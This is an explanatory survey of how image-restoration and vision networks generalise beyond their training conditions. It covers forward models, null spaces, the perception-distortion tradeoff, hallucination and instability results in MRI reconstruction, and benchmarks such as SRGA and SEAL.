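# How well learned computer vision holds up outside its training conditions: image restoration and the measurement of robustness

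## Recognising objects, recovering scenes, and what it means to generalise

Computer vision is the field of computer science concerned with extracting information from images. Most current systems are neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by running it on many examples and adjusting these numbers a little each time to improve its answers. The network learns to tell a cat from a fox from the examples rather than from a rule someone wrote, so it is an open question what it will do with images unlike the examples.

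Engineers build vision systems for three purposes, each with its own standard for a correct answer. The most familiar purpose is to recognise objects as a person would. A classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "bicycle", which is correct if people looking at the same photograph would agree. People supply the labels for both training and testing.

An image restoration model takes a degraded image and estimates the clean one. Degradation is anything that makes the recorded image differ from a clean image of the scene (whatever was in front of the camera or scanner), such as blur, noise, haze, compression or missing measurements. Because the estimate is judged against the scene, it can look convincing to everyone who sees it and still be wrong.

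A network can also detect signals that people cannot see. Eye specialists cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph any better than chance, but *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports networks that can, in patients with diabetic eye disease. The networks' answers have to be checked against the patient's sex, because nobody can judge them by looking at the photograph. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a similar model, trained on 175,825 retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was right 86.5% of the time on that collection and 78.6% on photographs from outside it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept most of its advantage over chance on the outside photographs.

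### The forward model

Restoration starts from a description of how the image went wrong. Ongie, Jalal and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, use one that covers most of the field:

y = A(x) + n

Here x is the clean image of the scene, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the recording. A is what the camera or scanner does to the scene, and n is random noise. The equation is called the forward model because it goes from the scene to the recording. Restoration works backwards from y to x, so it is an inverse problem.

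In motion blur, for example, the camera moves while the shutter is open, and each point of light smears along a short path. Each recorded pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours along that path. A is this averaging, and the set of weights is the blur kernel. The camera's exact motion is usually unknown, so the restorer has to estimate the kernel as well as the image.

A photograph taken in a dim room is mathematically simpler. Here A(x) = x, so all the damage comes from n. The sensor catches little light, which makes each pixel somewhat too bright or too dark.

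A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image (its Fourier transform), rather than recording pixels directly. It collects these measurements in batches while the patient lies still, so skipping some batches shortens the scan. A then weights the image by the sensitivity of the receiving coil, takes the Fourier transform, and deletes the entries that the scanner skipped. The recording therefore holds fewer numbers than the image that must be reconstructed from it.

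In all three cases more than one scene can fit the recording, so something besides the recording has to choose among them. That something is the prior, the model's assumptions about how scenes usually look. Older methods wrote the prior by hand. They searched for the image x that makes

½‖A(x) − y‖² + r(x)

as small as possible. The left-hand term measures how badly x disagrees with the recording, and r(x) is a penalty on images that look unlikely, for instance images that are not smooth away from their edges. A trained network gets its prior from its training images instead.

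### Training on pairs, and where the pairs come from

The usual method trains a network to map degraded images directly to clean ones, using pairs that each contain a clean image and a degraded version of it. The network estimates the clean image from the degraded one, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual clean image. Ongie and colleagues note that such networks typically perform very well but are sensitive to changes in the measurement process, A, and that each change requires a new network.

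Real pairs of clean and degraded photographs are hard to collect because nothing else in the scene can change between the two shots. By the time fog lifts, the light has changed and the cars have moved. Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, call it nearly impossible to collect perfectly aligned pairs of hazy and clear photographs on a large scale. *IG-Diff* (2026), which deals with night scenes in bad weather, cites camera shake as another obstacle. Even a small shift between the two frames spoils a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Autochromes, the first commercially successful colour photographs, suffer from a green dye that bleeds into its surroundings, and *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) points out that a clean version of an old plate usually no longer exists.

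So most researchers take clean photographs and run the forward model on a computer. *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026) is a fair sample of the practice. It starts from one collection of clean photographs, DIV2K, and derives a separate training set for each degradation:

- For noise, the program adds random values to the pixels.
- For motion blur, it draws artificial camera paths of chosen length, direction and curvature.
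- For haze, it estimates how far away each pixel is and fades the distant ones more.
- For rain, it paints streaks in layers, thinner and more out of focus with distance.

The pairs align perfectly and take almost no effort to make, but the network learns to undo this particular way of degrading images. *HarnessIR* (2026) stresses that degradations in real photographs interact, which makes them difficult to simulate.

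In *RealRestorer*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attribute poor results on real photographs partly to narrow simulated training data, and they try two remedies. First, they improve the simulation by averaging successive video frames to produce motion blur and by blending about 200 collected haze patterns and 200 real rain patterns into the computed ones. Second, they gather degraded photographs from the web and have a strong image model generate a clean version of each. The degradation in these pairs is real, but the clean image is an estimate, so the new network is trained to reproduce any detail the image model invented. Yang and colleagues run automatic checks for changed content and review a subset of the pairs by hand, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

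### Four families of restoration model

*How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models into four families, and the differences between these families matter for nearly every result on generalisation.

Networks trained to minimise squared pixel error tend to produce smooth, slightly textureless images. When several sharp images would fit the recording, their average has the lowest expected squared error, so the network learns to output something close to that average.

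Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish restored images from real photographs. The restoring network learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) introduced the method to super-resolution, which enlarges a small image while filling in detail.

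Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into pure noise (*Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors*, 2025), so they can generate a realistic image from noise. For restoration, the degraded image guides the generation. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) distinguishes models trained on pairs of degraded and clean images from methods that use a ready-made diffusion model as the prior and add the forward model only when restoring an image. Such methods can handle a new degradation by changing the forward model A, without new training.

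General image editors, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, edit an image according to a written instruction, which can be a restoration task such as "remove the blur". Whether they outperform specialised restorers depends on how the results are judged. *MDTD-ArtIR* (2026) describes models of this kind as often performing better. Zuo and colleagues tested Nano Banana Pro on 14 tasks and 40 datasets and found that its results often looked better than the specialists' but scored lower when compared with the clean reference images. When asked to remove haze, it repeatedly added a vivid blue sky to scenes that had been overcast. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (Sun, Yin and Dong, 2026) reports that people also preferred the output of its successor, though that output tended to contain exaggerated detail.

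A hallucination is detail in a restored image that was not in the scene. It is a risk of generative restoration, which uses models trained to produce realistic images, though some families of these models add more detail than others. In the human ratings that Yin and colleagues collected, diffusion models and general generators sometimes produced too much detail, while pixel-error and adversarial models never did.

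### Reading the scores: PSNR and SSIM

Two scores dominate the literature, and both need a reference image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract the restored image from the reference pixel by pixel, square the differences, and average them. Then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. An MSE of 210, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels out of 255, gives 24.9 dB.

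Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in decibels corresponds to a ratio of errors. A gain of d decibels multiplies the squared error by 10^(−d/10). For 3 dB that factor is 0.50, so the squared error halves. For 0.5 dB it is 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. (When a paper averages PSNR over many images, the ratio holds for the geometric mean of their errors.)

Published comparisons contain both large and small gaps between models. *A Survey on All-in-One Image Restoration* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tabulates results for models that handle several degradations with one network. On a standard dehazing test, PromptIR (2023) scores 30.58 dB and the best entry scores 33.53 dB, with close to half the error. On a denoising test at medium noise, PromptIR scores 31.31 dB and the best entry scores 31.83 dB, with 11 percent less error, a difference few people would notice by eye.

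PSNR ignores what kind of error an image contains. Structural similarity (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced, tries to repair this. It slides a small window over both images and compares three things inside it: average brightness, contrast, and structure, meaning whether the pixels rise and fall together. For a window a in one image and b in the other,

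SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

The μ's are the average brightnesses, σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations (the contrast), and σₐ_b is the covariance, which is large when the two patterns match. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by values near zero. The final score is the average over all windows and reaches 1 only when the images are identical.

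Wang and colleagues demonstrated the difference between PSNR and SSIM on a photograph of a boat. They distorted it in five ways, tuning each to an MSE of 210, so all five versions have a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The SSIM was 0.99 after brightening the whole picture evenly, 0.71 after blurring, and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression.

Neither score is enough to determine whether an image looks real. Minimising squared error also maximises PSNR, so networks trained that way are optimised directly for the PSNR test, while the generative families are trained for something else. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (2026), the report of an annual competition, ranked entries once by PSNR and once by a blend of seven perceptual scores. The team VEPG came second on perceptual quality but 25th on PSNR, with 25.61 dB. The runner-up on PSNR reached 33.45 dB, which corresponds to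 about a sixth of VEPG's squared error, but came tenth on perceptual quality. One team won both rankings, so the two goals are not strictly exclusive. Some of the perceptual scores are no-reference quality scores, which rate how good an image looks without comparing it with a clean one. This makes them convenient for real photographs, which have no clean reference, but they cannot detect errors such as a blue sky that should have been grey.

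### Distribution shift

A model's test images usually come from the same source as its training images. Researchers call such a test in-distribution. Success on it shows that the model has done more than memorise its examples, but does not show how the model will do on images from elsewhere, which are called out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is the difference between the images a model trained on and those it is used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that the probabilities of the various cases differ between training and use.

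For recognition it helps to split the probability of a case into two factors:

p(image, label) = p(image) × p(label | image)

In covariate shift, the images change but the correct way to label them does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, when brightness and contrast are different but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes. Suppose one team of annotators labels mugs as "cup" and another gives them their own class. A model trained on the first team's labels will be less accurate on the second team's, although it handles the photographs exactly as well as before. A drop in accuracy is evidence that a model copes poorly with new images only if the labels have kept their meaning, and a newly collected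 test set can easily change both the images and what the labels mean.

Restoration has no labels to redefine, since its target is the scene, but the scenes or the forward model can still differ from those in training. If a model trained on faces has to restore printed text, its prior is wrong. If the forward model changes, the same recording may have a different correct restoration. For example, faint speckle on a wool coat is probably noise if the sensor was poor, but probably the texture of the wool if the sensor was good. A network trained only on poor sensors will smooth that texture away even when the sensor is good.

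The first question is whether restoration models still recover a scene when the scene or its degradation differs from those in their training pairs. The second is how to measure robustness, in restoration or in recognition, so that a good test result predicts good behaviour outside the test.

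## What mathematics says a degraded image can reveal

Some limits on restoration apply to every model, whatever its size or training, because they come from the forward model y = A(x) + n. If two scenes x produce the same recording y, no calculation on y alone can determine which scene was recorded. A model can choose between them only by using the prior it learned from its training images, so the harm a distribution shift can do depends on how much of the scene the recording does not determine.

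### The null space

In motion blur, image shrinking and MRI, A is linear: each recorded number is a weighted sum of the scene's pixel values. The null space of A is the set of all patterns z for which A(z) = 0. Adding such a pattern to the scene leaves the recording exactly as it was:

A(x + z) = A(x) + A(z) = A(x)

Mathematicians also call this set the kernel of A, which has nothing to do with the blur kernel.

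Suppose a program shrinks a photograph by replacing each 8×8 block of pixels with its average. Each average gives one equation for 64 unknown pixel values, so the null space has 63 dimensions per block. It contains every pattern that sums to zero within each block, and adding any of these patterns to the photograph leaves the averages unchanged. *Does the inequality kill super-resolution?* demonstrates this with a picture that changes completely. A draft textbook chapter, *Super-resolution and image priors*, gives the practical example of a distant number plate reduced to a few grey squares, which fit a 3 as well as an 8.

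The null space in medical imaging is also large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) considers an MRI image of 256×256 pixels, or 65,536 values. A scanner that collects a quarter of the usual measurements records 16,384 numbers, leaving a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

Blur often weakens a pattern without erasing it. Fine stripes, for example, may leave a trace in the recording that is fainter than the noise. Mathematicians call such a forward model ill-conditioned. Even if its null space contains only zero, recovering the stripes requires amplifying their trace enormously, which amplifies the noise too. In practice, patterns that the blur nearly erases are almost as hard to recover as patterns it erases completely.

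Better measurements can shrink the null space. Some phones take a rapid burst of frames, and the tremor of the user's hand shifts the scene by a fraction of a pixel between them. Each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, so the combined frames contain real detail that no single frame does. A larger network applied to a single frame can add missing detail only from its prior.

### Two pixels and one measurement

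Suppose a sensor records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, and the reading is 5. The scene was either (0, 10) or (10, 0), with equal probability. The null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1), and the two scenes differ by one of these, so the reading contains no information about which is correct.

A model trained to minimise squared error outputs (5, 5), the average of the two candidates. Each pixel is off by 5 whichever candidate is the true scene, so the mean squared error is 25. No other output has a lower expected error, even though (5, 5) is never the true scene.

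A model that picks one of the two candidates at random always produces an output that looks like a real scene. Half the time it is exactly right, with error 0, and half the time both pixels are off by 10, with error 100. The average error is 50, which is 3 dB worse.

A model could also compromise by outputting (5 − t, 5 + t) or its mirror image at random, with t between 0 and 5. Its average error is 25 + t². With t = 2.5, the output has half the contrast of a real scene and the error is 31.25. The first half of the contrast therefore adds 6.25 to the error, and the second half adds 18.75.

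All of these outputs average to 5. Checking a restored image against the recording would therefore not reveal which of them is wrong.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) formalized this conflict as a theorem in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between the true scene X and the restored image X̂, written E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ can be squared error or another measure of the difference between them. Perceptual quality is measured without reference to the true scene, as the distance d(p_X, p_X̂) between the probability distribution of real images and that of the model's outputs. A distance of zero is best.

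The total variation distance, d, determines how well an ideal observer can tell restored images from real ones. If the observer sees one image that is equally likely to be real or restored, it identifies which with probability ½ + ½d. In the two-pixel example, the observer recognizes (5, 5) as restored every time, but is right only half the time against the model that picks at random. Perceptual quality in this sense is a property of all the outputs together, so a model can fall short even if each image it produces is realistic. When a model always outputs (0, 10), the observer is right 75% of the time, because (10, 0) never comes from the model.

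The theorem concerns the best perceptual quality that any model can reach without exceeding a given distortion D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D grows. If d is also convex in its second argument, as total variation is, the curve is convex and therefore steepest at low distortion, where a small gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism.

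P(D) never rises as the limit on distortion loosens, because a looser limit only adds models to choose from. More surprisingly, switching to a better distortion measure does not remove the conflict. If a measure has a single best model for one distribution of scenes and degradations, and that model's outputs are realistic, some arbitrarily small change in the distribution makes the best model's outputs unrealistic. The tradeoff therefore also applies to SSIM and to measures that compare images by their features in a neural network, though Blau and Michaeli found it milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

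The proof assumes that scenes and degradations come from one fixed probability distribution, and that the degradation destroys information, so no model can recover every scene exactly. The limit applies even to an ideal model that uses the exact distribution. It concerns averages over that distribution, so a particular restored image can still be both realistic and correct.

A model that has not reached the limit can still improve in both accuracy and realism. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 super-resolution methods on these two measures and found that none excelled at both. Among the methods that came closest, the more accurate ones produced less realistic images, but weaker methods could improve on both measures at once.

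When distortion is measured as squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, a loss of 3 dB in PSNR. A model achieves this by drawing at random from the scenes that fit the recording, each with its correct probability, as in the two-pixel example. In the 2026 super-resolution competition, the entry ranked second on perceptual quality had a PSNR nearly 8 dB lower than the entry ranked second on PSNR. The competition measured perceptual quality differently, so the comparison is rough, but the tradeoff between perceptual quality and distortion can hardly explain more than 3 of those 8 dB.

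Finally, perfect perceptual quality is no evidence of accuracy. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would achieve it.

### What a shift does to a denoiser

The tradeoff takes the distribution of scenes and degradations as given. A denoiser for a single pixel shows what happens when it changes.

Let the scene value x have average 0 and variance 1, and let the recording be y = x + n, where the noise n has variance s. The denoiser multiplies y by a fixed number a. Its expected squared error is

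(1 − a)² + a²s

The first term is the error from shrinking the scene value, and the second is the remaining noise. Their sum is smallest at a = 1/(1 + s). If x and n are both Gaussian, no other denoiser, linear or nonlinear, does better.

Training at noise variance 0.25 gives a multiplier of a = 0.8 and an error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Blau and Michaeli use the same set-up to show that outputs can be made realistic with only a small increase in error. Raising a to 0.894 gives the outputs the same distribution as the scenes and increases the error to 0.211.

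At noise variance 1, the trained denoiser still multiplies by 0.8, so its error is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. A denoiser trained for this noise would multiply by 0.5 and have an error of 0.50. The mismatch raises the error by 36 percent, though the original denoiser still improves on the raw recording, whose error is 1.

With the opposite mismatch, where the noise is weaker than in training, the denoiser can do more harm than good. It shrinks even a noise-free recording by a fifth, damaging a perfect image, and leaving the recording alone is better whenever the noise variance is below about 0.11. A more flexible model could avoid both mistakes by estimating the noise level from the image and adjusting a.

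A change in the scenes themselves has a different effect. The full formula for the denoiser is

estimate = a × recording + (1 − a) × training average

The second term vanished above because the training average was 0. Suppose instead that the new scenes have an average of 2, two standard deviations away, and the same variance. The table gives the result for four denoisers, each used at the noise level it was trained on, so only the scenes have shifted.

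| Noise variance | Weight on the recording | Weight on the training average | Error on scenes like those in training | Error after the scene average moves to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.14 |

The worse the input, the more the output depends on the training data. With little noise, the denoiser's output is mostly what the sensor recorded, and the shift adds 0.16 to the error. At noise variance 9, nine tenths of the estimate is the training average, and the shift adds 3.24. Each denoiser is the best possible for the scenes it was trained on, so poor training does not explain the added error.

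The training data alone determine what a model restores in the null space. In the two-pixel example, if 90 percent of the training scenes were (0, 10) and 10 percent were (10, 0), the output that minimizes mean squared error is (1, 9), with an error of 9 on such scenes. If the proportions are reversed in use, the same output has an error of 73, while a model trained on the new proportions would again have 9. The sensor reads 5 in every case, so the user could not tell from the recordings that the scenes have changed.

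### When recovering detail makes a model unstable

A model is stable if small changes in the recording cause only small changes in its output. Vegard Antun and colleagues tested existing reconstruction networks for stability and reported that "tiny, almost undetectable perturbations" could cause severe artefacts, as quoted in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020). The perturbations were computed to do as much damage as possible. The networks also had trouble with features missing from their training images and with changes in the number of measurements. Unlike standard methods, some did not improve when given more measurements.

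Gottschling and colleagues, including Antun, then looked for a mathematical cause. Their paper *The Troublesome Kernel*, first released in 2020 and published in its final form in *SIAM Review* in 2025, traces the problem to details in or near the null space.

Suppose the two-pixel sensor instead weights the pixels slightly unequally, recording 0.501 times the left pixel plus 0.499 times the right. The scene (0, 10) now gives 4.99 and (10, 0) gives 5.01, so a model can tell them apart. But it must turn a change of 0.02 in the recording into a change of 10 in each pixel, an amplification of 500, so noise of 0.02 can make it output the wrong scene. A stable model could output something close to (0, 10) for both readings, but then its output shows a false pattern whenever the scene was (10, 0). It could also output (5, 5) for both and lose the detail.

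The general theorem on instability takes two scenes x and x′ whose recordings differ by at most a small number η. If a model restores both to within η, then close to the recording of x it must amplify some disturbance by a factor of at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a difference. For scenes that differ by 1 and η = 0.01, the factor is 98. Some disturbance no larger than η also makes the model output x′ when the scene was x.

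A stable model can still hallucinate. Let d be a detail whose recording has size at most δ. Suppose the model restores the scene x + d to within δ, and its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the detail is then removed from the scene and noise of size at most δ is added to the recording, the recording changes by at most 2δ and the output by at most 2Lδ. The output is therefore still within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d, although the scene no longer contains d. With δ = 0.01 and L = 10, this distance is at most 0.21, so a detail of size 1 would still be largely present.

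Gottschling and colleagues showed this by training a network on a brain image with two artificial details, using a fifth of the full MRI measurements. The details were a small Mickey Mouse chosen from the null space and a thumb that left a clear trace in the measurements. When the researchers removed both, the network's output still contained the mouse but not the thumb. A network could likewise add a tumour or lesion that is not there if its trace in the measurements would be faint enough, and by the same argument in reverse, a network could delete a real one. Researchers have since documented invented details in real scans and enlarged images of faces.

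These theorems assume a linear forward model and a continuous restoration method, and they apply to both networks and older methods. The key assumption is that the method accurately restores a detail that barely affects the measurements. The conclusion does not apply to a method that leaves such details out, but that method will miss them when they are real. The conclusion also does not apply if no two plausible scenes produce nearly the same recording. Classical methods for sparse images, which a few large coefficients can describe, come with conditions on A that guarantee this, but only if the real scenes are close to sparse.

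Two further claims in the paper are weaker than they appear. Gottschling and colleagues write that hallucinations and instabilities "are not rare events". For general random noise, they prove only that the probability is above zero, so it could still be tiny. They obtain a probability close to one by choosing noise with a suitable average, and they note that this result does not specify how large the noise's variance may be. They also prove that for any stable model with small error on its training scenes, there are infinitely many larger collections of scenes on which it hallucinates with high probability. This does not establish whether the brains in a hospital's scans form such a collection.

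Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, offer a way to approach that question for a given imaging system. They consider all the plausible scenes that could have produced a recording and measure how far apart two of them can be. The largest such distance over all recordings limits how large a transferred detail can be, provided that the model outputs only plausible scenes that match its input. Smaller false details are unavoidable for models that are too stable, or whose outputs for one recording vary too little. Iagaru and colleagues estimate these distances from the forward model and a sample of plausible scenes, without knowing the true scene behind a recording. Because the estimate depends on the sample, the guarantee does not cover a patient whose anatomy resembles nothing in it.

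### The reply: networks against a classical method

Genzel and colleagues objected that Antun's group had computed worst-case disturbances only for networks, so nobody could tell whether the networks were unusually fragile or the problem itself was hard. They chose total-variation minimisation as the benchmark. Among all images that match the recording to within the noise, this classical method selects the one with the least total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Mathematicians have proved that its error grows at most in proportion to the noise when the image consists of flat regions with sharp edges and A meets suitable conditions.

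They trained more than 25 networks on several problems, including artificial test images and real scans from fastMRI, a public MRI collection. For each method and noise level they ran a search for the disturbance e that maximises the restoration error:

maximise ‖R(y₀ + e) − x₀‖ subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η

Here R is the method, x₀ the true scene and y₀ its noiseless recording. The same search was run against total-variation minimisation, so that method was also tested on disturbances designed specifically for it.

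In every problem, some of the networks withstood worst-case disturbances at least as well as the classical method, total-variation minimisation. All the networks handled random noise well, and they were more accurate than total-variation minimisation at medium and high noise levels. Both kinds of method did much worse under worst-case disturbances than under random noise of the same size.

Stability depended heavily on the training data. Networks trained on noiseless recordings could become unstable on noisy ones, and adding random noise during training was an effective remedy. Genzel and colleagues suspect that the networks in the earlier study were trained without added noise. Gottschling and colleagues later illustrated the tradeoff between accuracy and stability with three versions of one network. The version trained without noise ranked first in accuracy and last in stability, and the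 version trained with heavy noise ranked the opposite way.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which apply only to models that recover details the measurements barely register. Genzel and colleagues suggest that their networks may have learned not to recover such details. Their evidence comes from experiments that use optimisation to search for the worst disturbance. The search can miss it, so a method that withstands the disturbances it finds may still have an undiscovered weakness. They explicitly do not claim that every network is stable.

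Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, reached a less reassuring result with two kinds of network already trained on fastMRI data. They searched for a disturbance that would make the network add a short white line to the middle of the scan and leave the rest unchanged, rather than one that would maximise the overall error. They succeeded with disturbances too small to see. The average PSNR between simple reconstructions of the clean and disturbed measurements was 50 to 62 dB, depending on the network and body part. Between the networks' own outputs, it was 26 to 42 dB.

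The two studies differ in what they count as failure. A thin line adds little to an image's total error, so a network can keep that error low and still insert a false detail that matters to a doctor. The studies also used different networks, and Buğday and colleagues did not run their attack on a classical method. In their reading, most published work favours the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but researchers have not reached a consensus.

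## Controlled experiments: restoring images with degradations the model never saw

In theory, a change in the forward model can make a network less accurate. To measure this effect in practice, researchers degrade clean photographs by computer, train a network on some of the degradations and test it on others. If the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, unfamiliar scenes cannot explain a lower score. The researchers also have the clean version of every photograph, so they can compute PSNR and SSIM.

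The test degradation can be a stronger version of one used in training, such as noise with a standard deviation of 75 after training on noise up to 50. It can have a different pattern, such as rain streaks drawn by another program, or combine degradations from training, such as blur and noise. It can also be a type that the network never trained on, in which case researchers call the test zero-shot.

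Controlled experiments cover only degradations that someone thought to simulate. *Bend the Basics* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that real photographs may also be affected by the camera's own processing, earlier compression, unknown blur, and distortion from sensors that record an image row by row.

### Learning the rain instead of the scene

Networks that remove rain well in the laboratory often leave it untouched when the streaks look different from those in training. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in *Networks are Slacking Off*. Rain suits this purpose because it is simple to simulate by adding an image of bright streaks on black to the clean background.

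The experiments used three kinds of network, trained on between 8 and 30,000 background patches of 128×128 pixels, taken from faces, natural scenes, comics or buildings. The training streaks were 20 to 40 pixels long and tilted by up to 30 degrees. The test streaks came from a different simulation but look much the same to a person.

PSNR can mislead here. A network that leaves all the rain in place but preserves the background perfectly can outscore one that removes the rain and slightly shifts the colours. Gu and colleagues therefore scored the two jobs separately, using a mask M that is 1 where there is rain and 0 elsewhere:

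E_R = √mean[(M·output − M·input)²]

E_B = √mean[((1 − M)·output − (1 − M)·clean)²]

E_R measures how much the network changed the rainy pixels, so higher is better. E_B measures the damage to the rest of the image, so lower is better.

Networks trained on only eight patches removed much of the unfamiliar rain. Removal got worse as the number of patches grew, and had largely stopped by 256. Every network trained on 1,024 to 30,000 patches failed. The pattern held for all three kinds of network and all four kinds of background.

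Gu and colleagues attribute this to the network learning whichever is simpler, the rain or the backgrounds, since learning to recognise either can reduce its training error. With thousands of varied backgrounds, the rain is simpler, so the network learns the particular streaks it trains on and ignores others. When there are only eight backgrounds, they are simpler than the rain, so the network learns them and removes whatever does not look like them.

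Training on fewer backgrounds makes a network worse at reconstructing new ones. Gu and colleagues report that 256 images are enough to handle most image content, but in this experiment, networks trained on that many images had already lost most of their ability to remove unfamiliar rain. E_R also improves with any change to a rainy pixel, including a change to the wrong value. The finding is therefore strong evidence that adding clean images alone does not make a network robust to new rain, but weaker evidence that a small training set gives good restorations.

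*Masked training* keeps the large training set and makes the network's task harder instead. *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising* (2023) attributes poor generalisation in denoising to overfitting: the network learns the training noise rather than the content of images. The method hides part of the information during training, including features inside the network's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. To fill the gaps, the network has to learn how images usually continue, not just recognise the noise. A network trained this way on Gaussian noise still removed other types of noise reasonably well. In terms of the two-pixel example, masking makes the network rely more on its prior for scenes, which helps with new noise but leaves it vulnerable to errors on new scenes.

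### A deblurring network meets added blur and noise

In *Beyond the Ground Truth*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested FFTformer, a network for removing motion blur, on blurred photographs with further degradations added. The photographs came from GoPro, a standard collection of blurred and sharp video frames. FFTformer scored 24.56 dB with extra Gaussian blur and 24.35 dB with added white noise.

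*Learning to Restore More* (Gao, Ma and Chen, 2026) lists 33.49 dB for ALGNet, another specialist deblurring network, on ordinary motion blur. FFTformer's squared error with the added blur is about eight times ALGNet's on ordinary motion blur. But the added blur also erases detail that no network could recover, so only part of this difference is a failure to generalise. Separating the two effects would require training a network on the combined blur.

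Ryou and colleagues then added a second network to refine FFTformer's output. This brought the images hardly any closer to the clean originals pixel by pixel. PSNR rose by 0.02 dB with the extra blur and by 0.06 dB with the noise, which means 0.5 and 1.4 percent less squared error. But MUSIQ, a quality score that doesn't use the clean image, rose sharply, from 22.4 to 42.9 with the extra blur and from 30.1 to 41.9 with the noise. SSIM, which does use the clean image, rose more modestly, from 0.753 to 0.767 with the extra blur and from 0.587 to 0.618 with the noise.

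### Scoring generalisation itself

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Super-Resolution Networks*, argue that image quality and generalisation are different properties. Simple interpolation gives mediocre images but behaves the same way on every kind of input. They define good generalisation as consistent processing across degradations, and their index, SRGA, measures it inside the network:

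1. Run the network on two sets of images, one with a degradation it handles well and one with the degradation under test.
2. Record the features in the layer just before the output, and compress those of each image to 300 numbers by principal component analysis.
3. Pool the numbers for each set and fit a generalised Gaussian, a bell curve whose width α and shape β can vary: p(x) ∝ exp(−(|x|/α)^β).
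4. Measure how far apart the two curves are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] dx, which is zero when they are identical.

A smaller distance means better generalisation. The index needs no clean images, so researchers can also apply it to real photographs. It relies on an earlier finding that these features vary mainly with the degradation rather than the image's content.

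But a network can process images consistently and still restore them badly. For example, a network that gave the same output for every input would have a distance of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing image quality first and using SRGA only to separate models of similar quality.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, keep PSNR but change the test set and the standard of comparison. They calculate that ten types of degradation, each at ten strengths and applied in any order, give 10! × 10¹⁰ combinations, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Researchers usually test on a small random sample of these, and which network scores higher can depend on the sample. When two super-resolution networks, BSRNet and RealESRNet, were compared, one led by 0.23 dB on one random sample and the other led by 0.18 dB on a second.

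SEAL replaces the random sample with 100 representative cases. Zhang and colleagues degraded one photograph in 10,000 ways, grouped the results by their colour histograms, and took the degradation at the centre of each group. For each case they trained a small and a large network on that degradation alone. The small specialist's score Aᵢ is the acceptance line for case i, and the large specialist's score Eᵢ is the excellence line. If the general model under test scores Qᵢ, then

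acceptance rate = (number of cases with Qᵢ > Aᵢ) / (number of cases)

relative performance ratioᵢ = σ((Qᵢ − Aᵢ) / (Eᵢ − Aᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The ratio is 0.5 at the acceptance line and 0.73 at the excellence line. If the specialists score 24 and 25 dB and the general model scores 24.5 dB, the ratio is σ(0.5) = 0.62. Because a hard degradation lowers the specialists' scores too, the lines control for difficulty, which the deblurring test did not do.

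| Network | Average PSNR (dB) | Acceptance rate | Average ratio where it passes | Average ratio where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSRNet | 22.77 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| RealESRNet-GD | 22.82 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
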